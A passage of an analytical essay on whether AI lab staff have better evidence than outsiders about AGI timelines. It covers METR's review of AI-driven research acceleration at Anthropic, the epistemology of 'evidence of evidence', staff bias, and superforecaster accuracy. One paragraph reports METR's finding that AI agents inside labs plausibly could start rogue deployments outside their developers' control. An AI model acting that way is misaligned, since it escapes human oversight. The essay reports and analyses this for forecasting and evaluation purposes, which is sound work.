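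AI research acceleration, the factor by which using AI speeds up progress in building better AI, is therefore lower than 1.9. Eighty per cent of the rise from 1 to 1.9 is 0.72, which gives an acceleration of about 1.7. The AI Futures Project took the same figure from the assessment.

The interviews show why it is hard to estimate how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share, so even people with direct access to the company's work can disagree about it.

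In informal Slack polls in October, staff voting with emoji said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how this could be true even if the company improves its models only twice as fast.

Cotra reasons that a model's capabilities depend on both training compute and algorithms. If each supplied half of earlier progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. She uses a range of two to three times, to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally in a simple model of research, labour must increase by the square of the increase in the rate of algorithmic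 progress, so between four and nine times. She raises the estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

The match with the emoji polls is suggestive, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Cotra's figure of ten depends on an assumption about compute that economists have reason to examine. A large gain in labour also does not mean that AI can do research alone. METR reported that AI could not yet do major work entirely on its own in the parts of training that matter most, though researchers saw early signs that it soon might.

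### The two versions of the August risk report

Anthropic already had an estimate close to METR's in the summer. The company publishes reports on its models' risks, and METR saw both the public and private versions of the August 2026 report.

In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported this as a finding that research was not yet twice as fast. In the private version, according to Brinsa, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

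The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, and the public sentence described the central estimate accurately, but it was vague. Readers could not tell whether "significantly faster" meant 1.3 or 1.97, and 1.3 would leave most AGI forecasts roughly unchanged. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The vagueness also affected what outsiders could conclude about Anthropic's safety policy. As Cotra describes it, the policy's threshold is met if overall progress is, or the company expects it to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low. But METR thinks it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning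 threshold by then.

If METR is right, the public learned of this about sixteen weeks late. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

Readers also had to take much of the February 2026 report on trust. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey. When a company only summarizes such evidence, outsiders learn its conclusion but can't judge how strongly the data support it.

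### What outsiders expected, and how far they moved

METR's assessment is close to a natural experiment on whether outsiders have evidence as good as lab staff's. A few outsiders saw much of what well-placed lab staff see, and many others read their conclusions. If outsiders already had equally good evidence, the assessment should not have changed their forecasts much.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that among staff who used its models heavily, the median estimate of the speed-up was two times and the mean was more than three. In a thread quoted in *wunan's shortform*, METR's Hjalmar Wijk said he suspected that these figures were inflated, and added that, taken at face value, they meant even the most aggressive scenarios had underestimated progress. Mowshowitz reports that the METR team had not expected substantial acceleration.

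Other specialists were cautious too. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* forecast that AI might roughly double the speed of research engineering inside the leading companies by early 2027. That is a smaller claim than METR's, because engineering is only part of what drives progress. Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. An acceleration of 1.7 times by November was very unlikely even in the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model from August.

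After the assessment, most of the METR team estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before. AI probably caused part of that increase, about 0.7 times the normal pace, and that part alone is more than twice the largest increase in Greenblatt's range.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report, called it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She thought a naive reading pointed to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected, including the forecasters who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress.

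The change is clearest in the AI Futures Project's forecasts. Over about three months, Kokotajlo's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved one to two years earlier, from around the end of 2028 to some time in 2027, largely because of METR's report. Both forecasts assumed no deliberate slowdown, so that assumption doesn't explain the revision.

Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI news closely, made only minor updates because he had already taken the labs' public claims seriously. Six weeks before the assessment, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document that describes its tests of the model. Mowshowitz argues that anyone who made a major update had previously made a mistake.

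This is partly right, since a forecaster who expected a speed-up of 1.2 in late September had to set aside a published claim of at least 1.5. But that was not obviously unreasonable, because a company's estimate of its own speed-up is weaker evidence than the data behind it, and the staff surveys that outsiders could read had known flaws. The assessment supplied both data and the judgement of people who did not work for Anthropic.

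For most readers, it was mainly the latter. Cotra and the AI Futures Project responded to a redacted report, so they relied partly on METR's word that the hidden evidence supported the same conclusions. Their revisions show that METR's findings were news to well-informed outsiders, but not exactly how much those outsiders would have changed their views if they had read the files themselves.

### Whether public models would have shown the speed-up

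Anyone can plot the scores of released models, so the assessment might only have told outsiders what they could have worked out themselves. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Claude Haiku system card, to about 1.9, which is a small change given an interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The internal models made more difference to the shape of the trend. Mowshowitz says that with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, when Mythos appeared, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Adding the internal models made that argument much harder to sustain. Brinsa likewise reports that newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible than a one-time jump.

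These findings lead to very different forecasts. If a milestone is three years away at the old pace, a one-time jump worth six months of progress brings it to two and a half years away and moves every later milestone forward by the same six months. A lasting doubling of the pace brings it to a year and a half away and moves later milestones forward by more. Someone who had only the public scores could reasonably have assumed the jump.

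Other public data were just as hard to interpret. In spring 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reported that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold so far in 2026. The total could have sped up without either Anthropic or OpenAI growing faster, because Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so Anthropic made up an increasing share of it. Todd thought the crucial question was whether Anthropic could keep up its rate once it made up most of the total.

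A careful outsider could therefore have suspected a speed-up by the autumn of 2026, and some did, but public evidence was not enough to show that it would last.

### The limits of the insiders' evidence

METR studied only Anthropic. Anthropic's employees do not see the training results of OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so they are outsiders to those companies. The estimate of 1.4 from all developers' models gives some reason to doubt that the whole industry sped up as much as Anthropic did, although it could also reflect differences in how companies tune their models.

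Knowledge from inside one lab is stronger evidence that AGI is close than that it is far away, because AGI arrives as soon as any one company builds it. An employee who learns that their own lab is far ahead of its public models has a good reason to move their AGI forecast earlier. If they learn that a training run has failed, they have less reason to move it later, because a rival may have succeeded.

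The measured speed-up also covers only well-specified tasks. A model that solves more of them could still be poor at deciding what to investigate, managing a long project or dealing with a difficult client, and most definitions of AGI require such abilities. Insiders have better data on these abilities than the public does, such as the test of research judgement, but nothing as systematic as a benchmark index. The usual tests are also becoming less informative. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the public version, points out that the company's best task-based evaluations have saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them.

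METR writes that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers remained significantly uncertain even with access to the redacted evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic may have had an unusually slow period before October 2025, which would make the later pace look more impressive than it was. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

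Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is probably the most useful thing an insider could know about whether AGI will arrive early, but it covers only one year, and it is among the findings readers are least able to check because Anthropic redacted the details.

### How large the gap is for near and distant dates

For dates within about three years, the evidence gap is large. For a milestone three years away at the old pace, an outsider who expected progress to run at 1.15 to 1.3 times that pace would have predicted a wait of 2.3 to 2.6 years. At METR's central estimate of twice the old pace, the wait is 1.5 years, so the outsider's date would be ten to thirteen months too late. The AI Futures Project revised its forecast by somewhat more, one to two years. A gap of about a year, perhaps two, matters a great deal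 to someone asking whether AGI will arrive before 2030.

This evidence still leaves insiders with a wide range of dates. If the true pace were 1.3 times the old one, which would not have surprised METR, the same milestone would take 2.3 years. At three times the old pace, it would take one year. The evidence makes early dates more likely but does not identify a particular year. So on questions about the next three years, lab staff with access to training results and internal scores are not the evidential peers of academics, economists or superforecasters, who lack that access. Lab employees who have only used the latest internal model are much closer to being their peers.

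Inside knowledge can change a near-term forecast a lot while making little difference to forecasts for dates decades away. Suppose an outsider gives AGI a 5% chance by the end of 2029, 40% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. The 5% is a guess, and the other two are roughly the expert panel's figures. Suppose this person then sees lab evidence and raises the 5% to 15%, but learns nothing about what to expect if AGI has not arrived by the end of 2029. The remaining probability shrinks from 95% to 85%, and each later period loses the same proportion. The chance of AGI between 2030 and 2050 falls from 35% to about 31%, so the total by 2050 rises from 40% to only 46%. The total by 2100 rises from 80% to 82%.

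METR measured only one year of faster progress, and no training run in 2026 can show whether the pace will hold through the 2030s. If lab staff knew that progress would stay twice as fast for good, the calculation would change, because thirty years of work at the old pace would take fifteen. But people who expect AGI around 2050 often have other reasons, such as a missing ability that more computing power won't supply, or a demanding definition that includes price and commercial release. A lab's unpublished scores do little to settle whether those reasons are right, and today's secrets will be public or obsolete long before 2050.

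## What outsiders can learn from lab staff's word

Many lab employees, who have access to internal data that outsiders can't see, say openly that they expect rapid progress. If their statements count as evidence, academics, economists and superforecasters could close some of the gap in evidence without seeing the data themselves. Similarly, Ana would be sensible to raise her figure as soon as Ben mentioned the drinks on the back of the bill, even before she turned it over.

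### Evidence of evidence

The philosopher Richard Feldman summed up the idea in 2007 as "evidence of evidence is evidence", or more precisely, evidence that there is evidence for a claim is evidence for that claim. He was discussing religion, where a theist and an atheist may each have a private insight that they can't convey. Each knows that the other has one, and Feldman saw no reason for either to favour their own insight just because it was theirs.

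Tal and Comesaña give a more everyday case in *Is Evidence of Evidence Evidence?* A news item reports that cancer researchers have found strong evidence linking cancer to frequent phone use. Readers should become more confident of the link, even though they don't know what the evidence is.

The slogan doesn't always hold. In *Evidence of evidence is not (necessarily) evidence*, Fitelson (2011) imagines that someone draws a card at random from a standard deck. John knows which card it is, and we learn only that it is black. This raises the chance that John knows it is the ace of spades from 1 in 52 to 1 in 26, and that knowledge would prove that the card is an ace. But the chance that the card is an ace stays the same, at 4 in 52 before and 2 in 26 after, because learning that the card is black also rules out the two red aces.

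News about a lab could work the same way. If a company hires a hundred programming specialists, its staff are more likely to have seen a model master programming, which would be a sign that AGI is near. But they may also be less likely to have seen one learn to manage long projects in other fields, so the hiring could leave the chance of early AGI unchanged.

Tal and Comesaña reply that learning the card is black makes it more likely that John knows one particular thing, but no more likely that he knows something that proves the card is an ace. They think the useful principle is about whether any true evidence for the claim exists, no matter who has it. Even this principle needs an exception for news that undermines the support it reports, such as "there is evidence that it rained here a million years ago, but it didn't". In *Evidence of evidence is evidence under screening-off*, William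 Roche proposes that once we know whether the person has the evidence, the news itself must not make the claim any less likely. Tal and Comesaña consider this condition stricter than necessary. A company that announced breakthroughs mainly when it was running out of money would violate it.

In *"Peer Disagreement" and Evidence of Evidence*, Biro and Lampert reject the slogan for people who are only nearly peers. They think this covers all disagreeing "peers", because two people who had the same evidence and reasoned from it in the same way would reach the same conclusion. On their view, someone's dissent shows us only that they think they have evidence. Suppose a respected colleague claims that Lyndon Johnson was behind the assassination of John F. Kennedy. Until we see the evidence, we have better reason to doubt the colleague's judgement than to suspect Johnson. If we do see it and find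 it good, the evidence itself persuades us, and it no longer matters that our colleague had it first. Biro and Lampert accept that it is often reasonable to defer to someone better placed, but they count this as relying on authority rather than having evidence.

This distinction matters less to a forecaster than to a philosopher. Fitelson counts anything that raises a claim's probability as evidence for it, and someone who has to estimate the probability of AGI by 2029 can use a good reason to defer, whatever it is called. The objection is also weakest for near dates, because lab staff who see training results are better placed than outsiders to forecast them. But Biro and Lampert are right about parity, because an outsider who borrows a lab researcher's forecast may be about as accurate as the researcher but isn't as familiar with the evidence. Only the researcher could work out, for example,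 whether progress would continue during a shortage of chips.

How far an outsider should move also depends on how the staff arrived at their view. In *Evidence of Evidence as Higher-Order Evidence*, Eder and Brössel treat evidence of evidence as information about a person's epistemic state, which they model as the person's total evidence together with the reasoning commitments that take them from evidence to a degree of confidence. An employee's "60% by 2029" depends on both. Suppose she would have said 30% before she joined, and what she has seen since has raised it to 60%. Her odds have gone from 3:7 to 3:2, a factor of 3.5. An outsider who starts at 10% and trusts her interpretation of what she has seen should multiply their own odds by the same factor, which gives about 28%. If she already believed 55% when she joined, the factor is only about 1.2 and the outsider should move to 12%.

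### Whether staff would say it anyway

Mowshowitz thinks outsiders should have shortened their timelines long before METR's assessment of Anthropic. He writes that people with inside information were "already shouting from the rooftops" that what they knew implied short timelines. Anyone who believed them had already taken that information into account, so a report confirming it should have changed their timelines little.

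One objection is that lab staff would have said much the same without inside information. Someone who joined a lab because she expected AGI soon may keep saying so regardless of the results of training runs. Her word is useful evidence of rapid acceleration only to the extent that she is more likely to assert it when it is real than when it isn't.

Some illustrative numbers show how much this matters. An outsider starts with a 30% probability that rapid acceleration is under way. Staff would assert it with probability 0.9 if it is real and 0.6 if it is not. Once they assert it, the outsider's probability becomes:

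0.30 × 0.9 ÷ (0.30 × 0.9 + 0.70 × 0.6) = 0.27 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 39%

The staff's assertions have raised the outsider's probability by only nine points. If staff had made no such assertions, the probability would have changed more, falling to 0.03 ÷ 0.31, or about 10%.

Now an independent evaluator examines the lab. The evaluator would report acceleration with probability 0.8 if it is real and 0.2 if it is not. After a report of acceleration, the probability is:

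0.27 × 0.8 ÷ (0.27 × 0.8 + 0.42 × 0.2) = 0.216 ÷ 0.300 = 72%

The evaluator is a little more likely than the staff to miss a real acceleration, but much less likely to report an imaginary one.

Mowshowitz evidently trusted the staff more than this outsider does. If the probability that they would make a false assertion is only 0.1, the outsider should move from 30% to 79% on their word alone, and the evaluator's report adds another 15 points. He is therefore right about anyone who shares his view of the staff. But a large update need not reveal an earlier mistake. The outsider at 39% should expect the evaluator to report acceleration about 43% of the time, and should plan to move to 72% if that happens and to 14% if it doesn't. The probability-weighted average of those two estimates is 39%, so the outsider had no reason to start higher or lower. Mowshowitz and the people he criticises disagree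 about whether 0.1 or 0.6 was the better estimate of the probability that staff would make a false assertion.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report provides a little evidence on how far to trust staff's word. In it, the company used a staff survey to argue that its model could not automate research. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and said it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. So staff do not say yes to every question about AI's power, and here the outside evidence supported their answers. However, automating research entirely is a much stronger claim than speeding it up, so an enthusiast could deny the first while exaggerating the second.

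### An evaluator who asks the same people

The 72% figure assumes that the evaluator's errors are independent of the staff's. If the evaluator only interviewed employees and passed on their answers, it would report acceleration whenever they did, whether or not it was real, and the outsider should stay at 39%. Suppose instead that the evaluator is equally likely to analyze the question independently or to repeat what the staff said. Once the staff have asserted acceleration, the evaluator then reports it with probability 0.9 if it is real and 0.6 if it is not. The report therefore multiplies the odds of acceleration by 1.5, the same factor as the staff's word did.

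| Illustrative assumptions | After the staff's word | After the evaluator's report |
|---|---|---|
| Staff 0.9 and 0.6; evaluator independent | 39% | 72% |
| Staff 0.9 and 0.6; even chance that the evaluator repeats them | 39% | 49% |
| Staff 0.9 and 0.6; evaluator always repeats them | 39% | 39% |
| Staff 0.9 and 0.1; evaluator independent | 79% | 94% |

METR's assessment is partly independent of what lab staff say. It drew on employee surveys and interviews, as Lorica notes, but also on measurements, and a benchmark score doesn't depend on what employees hope. Even so, evaluators and staff can make the same mistake if they look at the same misleading data. Biro and Lampert discuss a detective who justifiably believes a man is guilty on the basis of evidence that someone else planted. At a lab, test answers might leak into a model's training data and raise its scores without making it more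 capable. An evaluator who relied on those scores would make the same mistake as the staff, even if both were honest.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to the company in other ways. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if the independence rules for auditors applied, and adds that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be independent, meaning that they should hold no equity in the company they assess, but this doesn't address social ties.

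METR's record suggests that these ties have not made its staff credulous. Its team had not expected much acceleration. In a May 2026 survey on AI use at work (METR 2026), METR's own employees gave lower estimates of AI's effect on the value of their work than any other subgroup. METR thinks this may be because they had in mind its earlier findings that people misjudge how much AI speeds them up.

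### Distortion in what staff believe

An employee can report her opinion honestly and still mislead outsiders if something other than the evidence shaped that opinion. Chen and Worsnip give the example of someone who is confident that a Democrat will win an election and then learns that he is prone to wishful thinking about politics. This gives him a reason to doubt his confidence, but it isn't evidence that the Democrat will lose. Similarly, bias among lab staff is a reason to discount their word, but it isn't evidence that AGI is far away. If there is a 90% chance that they would report acceleration whether or not it was real, an outsider who thought acceleration was 30% likely before hearing from them should still think so afterward.

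Recruitment is a likely source of such bias. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of the company's early employees came from the AI safety community. Many also came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose members came to rank AI among humanity's most neglected risks. People who worry about very powerful AI tend to expect it, so the founding team might have given early dates for AGI if polled before the company had trained any models.

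People who bet their careers on rapid progress in 2021 may have read the public evidence well, in which case the company selected for good judgement as well as for belief. Recruitment can explain why staff expect AGI early, but not why the same people later change their minds. If employees who joined in 2022 shortened their timelines in 2026, something they learned in between is a better explanation. A lab could test this by asking all recruits for a forecast on their first day and again every year.

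Counting how many employees agree is misleading when they share a culture. If ten employees each asserted acceleration independently, with the same 0.9 and 0.6, the outsider should move from 30% to 96%. If all ten got the idea from one internal memo, the outsider should stay close to 39%. Outsiders can't easily tell how uniform the culture is today. Anthropic has grown to more than 5,000 employees, and former staff told Nolan that it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture. Its researchers disagree about AI's share of the speed-up, which shows that they don't all repeat one view and makes any agreement among them about the speed-up itself somewhat stronger evidence.

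Work with AI can also feel more productive than it is. In METR's May survey, people's answers were broadly consistent with each other, but an early look at their public output suggested that the highest estimates were overstated. Consistent answers don't rule this out, because someone who overestimates their own productivity will probably give inflated answers throughout.

Owning shares may also affect what staff believe. Anthropic's market value reached about $1.76 trillion at the close of its first day of trading, and an employee with most of her savings in the company has a strong motive to believe good news about its models. Former employees offer a partial check because they no longer have a job to protect. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit in September over safety concerns, spoke at a protest outside the company's headquarters on the day it went public. The protesters wanted a ban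 on AI that builds more powerful AI by itself, a demand unlikely to raise the share price. But many former employees joined for the same reasons as those who stayed, so their word is less useful for addressing worries about recruitment and culture.

### Distortion in what staff say

Even employees with accurate beliefs may not report them accurately. Staff who own shares profit if the public expects rapid progress, so they have a motive to exaggerate in public even if they are realistic in private. But a company that misstates facts to investors risks lawsuits and penalties, so a figure in a securities filing is more credible than the same figure in an interview. This legal risk is a weaker safeguard for forecasts than for measurements, because it is hard to prove that someone didn't believe a prediction. Anthropic's November filing about its acceleration threshold relied on a forecast. The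 company's prospectus also warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This warning seems unlikely to be mere advertising, although companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and some investors may be drawn to a product that powerful.

Companies also have reasons to understate progress. Good results can show rivals which methods work, attract regulators and trigger obligations under a company's own safety policy. The vague public wording of Anthropic's August risk report, which Brinsa compared with the private version, may be an example.

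A company's secrecy gives its staff's claims extra weight only if it suppresses false claims more than true ones. Suppose confidentiality rules halve the chance that staff report acceleration, from 0.9 to 0.45 if it is real and from 0.6 to 0.3 if it isn't. A report still moves the outsider to 39%, because the ratio between the two chances is the same, but silence lowers the probability only to 25% instead of 10%. If staff hold back only when there is a real breakthrough to hide, the 0.9 falls towards 0.6 and their claims lose their value as evidence.

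Selective disclosure can mislead even when every published figure is true. If a lab tracks ten independent indicators, and each has a 10% chance of looking like acceleration by luck when nothing has changed, there is a 65% chance that at least one will, and the lab can publish that one. The remedy is for someone else to choose what to publish. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more editorial independence for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) than companies had given in earlier outside evaluations. METR reached a conclusion that the companies' marketing departments would not have chosen to publish: AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, in which they would operate outside their developers' control.

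Redwood Research has suggested that a third party survey or interview employees, managers and leaders. It also wants Anthropic to state its institutional view precisely, along with the views of key people such as co-founder Jared Kaplan. An employee might well tell an outside interviewer things she wouldn't say in public. These steps would help outsiders learn what staff really think, but not whether they are right. Checking that requires comparing their beliefs with measurements or with their earlier forecasts.

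Redaction hides the reasons for a conclusion, but not always the conclusion. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's own findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know that the published argument is incomplete, which they would not know if Anthropic had summarised its own data.

Outsiders can infer very little from the redactions. Biro and Lampert describe a congressman under investigation for taking a bribe at a hotel, who refuses to say whether he was ever there. He is hiding an affair, and the full story would clear him of bribery. Anthropic wanted to withhold whatever could help its rivals, which might be a method that works or a dead end they are still exploring. The amount of redaction is therefore a poor guide to how fast the company is progressing, and METR's conclusion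 is a better one because its staff read the hidden material. Mowshowitz goes further and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would show the evidence to people the company did not choose.

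## Whether forecasting skill carries over to AGI

Superforecasters don't see the labs' unpublished evidence, so for dates in the next few years they can hardly claim evidential parity with staff who do. They can claim to reason better. If their skill extends to AGI, they have a cognitive advantage over lab staff, and an outsider should take their forecasts seriously despite the evidence they lack. But they proved that skill on other subjects, and it may not carry over. Ben's long record of splitting restaurant bills correctly gives Ana good reason to trust him with the next bill, but much less reason to trust his estimate of what it would cost to build a restaurant.

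### How superforecasters earned their record

The Good Judgment Project asked thousands of volunteers for probabilities on questions such as whether a particular president would leave office before a given date, and let them revise their answers until each question closed. Each year the researchers ranked the volunteers by Brier score, the average squared error of their probabilities.

Tetlock has reported that about 70% of one year's superforecasters reached the top 2% again the next year. If only luck had put them there the first time, about 2% would have done so. As a group they also kept their lead over other forecasters, whereas a group that had only been lucky would have fallen back towards the average.

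Some of this lasting accuracy may come from working in teams. Once people had qualified, the researchers put them into small teams of superforecasters, who shared information and criticised each other's reasoning. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, cites the project's randomized trials as evidence that teams consistently outperform individuals. So a superforecaster who answers a survey alone may do somewhat worse than the record suggests.

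The 70% also comes from another year of the same kind of question, so it shows that the skill lasts, but not that it extends to new subjects or distant dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* specifies that superforecasters' record of accuracy is "over short time horizons".

### What the record doesn't measure

AGI differs from a tournament question in at least four ways, most obviously in its longer horizon. Over a year, a small mistake about the pace of change matters little. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold in a year, and one that doubles every six months grows fourfold. If they start out equal, the second is about seven times as large after ten years. A forecaster who is slightly wrong about the pace can therefore score well in a tournament and still be years off on when AGI will arrive.

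Base rates are also harder to find. Suppose that one in ten presidents leaves office in a typical year. A forecaster asked about the next six months can start at about 5% and adjust for a pending impeachment or a bad heart. AGI has never arrived, so there is no frequency to start from. By an old rule of Laplace's, an event that has not happened in n years has a chance of 1 − (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) of happening within the next m years. If we start counting in 1956, when AI research got its name, there have been 70 years without AGI, and the rule gives a 25% chance by the end of 2050. If we start in 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests by wide margins, there have been 14 years, and the rule gives 62%. Skill at using base rates doesn't settle which year to start from, and someone who knows the history of AI may choose it better.

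Tournament forecasters also get feedback that people can't get when forecasting the arrival of AGI. For example, a forecaster who learns that only 65% of their "80%" forecasts came true can be less confident next time.

Finally, the AGI questions are vague. It is usually clear whether a president has left office, but these questions depend on whether a majority of a panel, or one philosopher, will agree that a system qualifies. That might still suit superforecasters, who have more practice than most computer scientists at predicting what groups of people will decide.

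Superforecasters' geopolitical record therefore can't settle whether they reason well about AGI, and their forecasts about AI itself are better evidence. None of this shows that they reason badly about it.

### The 2022 tournament

The best test so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part, divided fairly evenly between superforecasters and experts on catastrophic risks. They answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, some of which would resolve within two or three years and some only in 2100.

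Participants in the tournament first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams of either superforecasters or experts, then joined mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The institute rewarded them for accuracy and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. In principle, this design was a good way for each group to learn what the other knew. Forecasting ended on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

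The two groups disagreed most sharply about AGI in the near term. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, while experts gave a 9% chance. The experts' figure was nine times the superforecasters' for 2030 and a little over twice theirs for 2050.

If the 2030 question resolves "no", we would learn almost nothing about which group understood AI better. Superforecasters would get a Brier score of 0.0001 and experts 0.0081 (lower is better), a difference of less than a hundredth of a point. If Bostrom has affirmed AGI by then, superforecasters would score 0.98 and experts 0.83, a difference about 19 times as large. Someone who thinks the event is more than 5% likely should expect the experts to score better on average, because 5% is halfway between the two forecasts.

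### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the outcomes. Four of these questions were about AI systems' performance on tests. Three covered the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

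| Result achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' squared error | Superforecasters' squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Mathematics olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 0.84 | 0.95 |

On the first three, the mean squared error is 0.50 for experts and 0.77 for superforecasters. Adding the olympiad raises these to 0.58 and 0.82. The percentages are probably the chances they gave to a score at least as high as the one achieved, so the result set the threshold. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would then give probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%, for an average squared error of one third. This is a fairer baseline than the 0.25 scored by someone who always says 50%. By that standard, progress surprised both groups, the superforecasters a good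 deal more than the experts.

Three test scores are still weak evidence about which group reasons better, because the same advances in language models raised all three, which makes them close to a single result. If the scores had been independent, the chance of all three would have been 2.3% on the experts' probabilities (0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435) and 0.13% on the superforecasters', making the results 17 times as likely on the experts' view of AI. If the scores rose and fell together completely, the chance of all three would equal the chance of the least likely one, which was 21.4% for the experts and 7.2% for the superforecasters, making the results only three times as likely on the experts' view. An outsider who began with even odds on whose view of AI was sounder should move to about 95% in favour of the experts' if the scores were independent, or about 75% if they moved together completely,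 which is probably closer to the truth.

Being wrong about one technology also doesn't show that a forecaster reasons poorly. The experts may have done better because they had read more about language models in 2022, in which case the two groups lacked evidential parity. Exchanging arguments should have narrowed that gap, but superforecasters may not have known which experts to believe.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants, 0.18 standard deviations, wasn't statistically significant. Both groups were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Both also underestimated progress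 in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology.

The climate questions suggest how superforecasters could do worse than experts on AI and still match them overall. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Superforecasters were too optimistic, but less so than the experts. A general habit of expecting less change than specialists do would explain their better climate forecasts and worse AI forecasts. That habit is useful if most technologies fall short of their enthusiasts' expectations, but it doesn't help identify the exceptions in advance.

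The performance of two simple algorithms supports this reading. One predicted no change, and the other extended the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither, partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, over five times the gap between the groups, but there was no evidence that even these medians beat trend extrapolation. Questions on which extending a trend works so well are a poor test of whether someone can predict when a trend will change.

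The most accurate participants did not share a view of the long run either. When the institute compared short-run accuracy with forecasts of various catastrophes by 2100, the correlations were all close to zero. Those forecasts were about risk, not when AGI will arrive. Still, an outsider could not have settled long-run disputes by following whoever had scored best in 2025, because there were good forecasters on every side.

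### What the panel expected of time horizons

In April–May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when a model would reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours on METR's software tasks, meaning 80% success at tasks of that length. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among members of the public.

They also forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The longest when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours. Superforecasters expected 3.5 hours, experts 3.4 and the public 3. On 8 May METR published a measurement of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Most of the growth that the panel expected over eight months had therefore happened before the survey closed.

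The horizon would have to double about every seven months to go from 1.5 hours to 3.5 by the end of December. That is close to the long-run trend, which Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts at a little less than two doublings a year from 2019 to 2025. Both groups seem to have used the long-run rate as a base rate. But by November, horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

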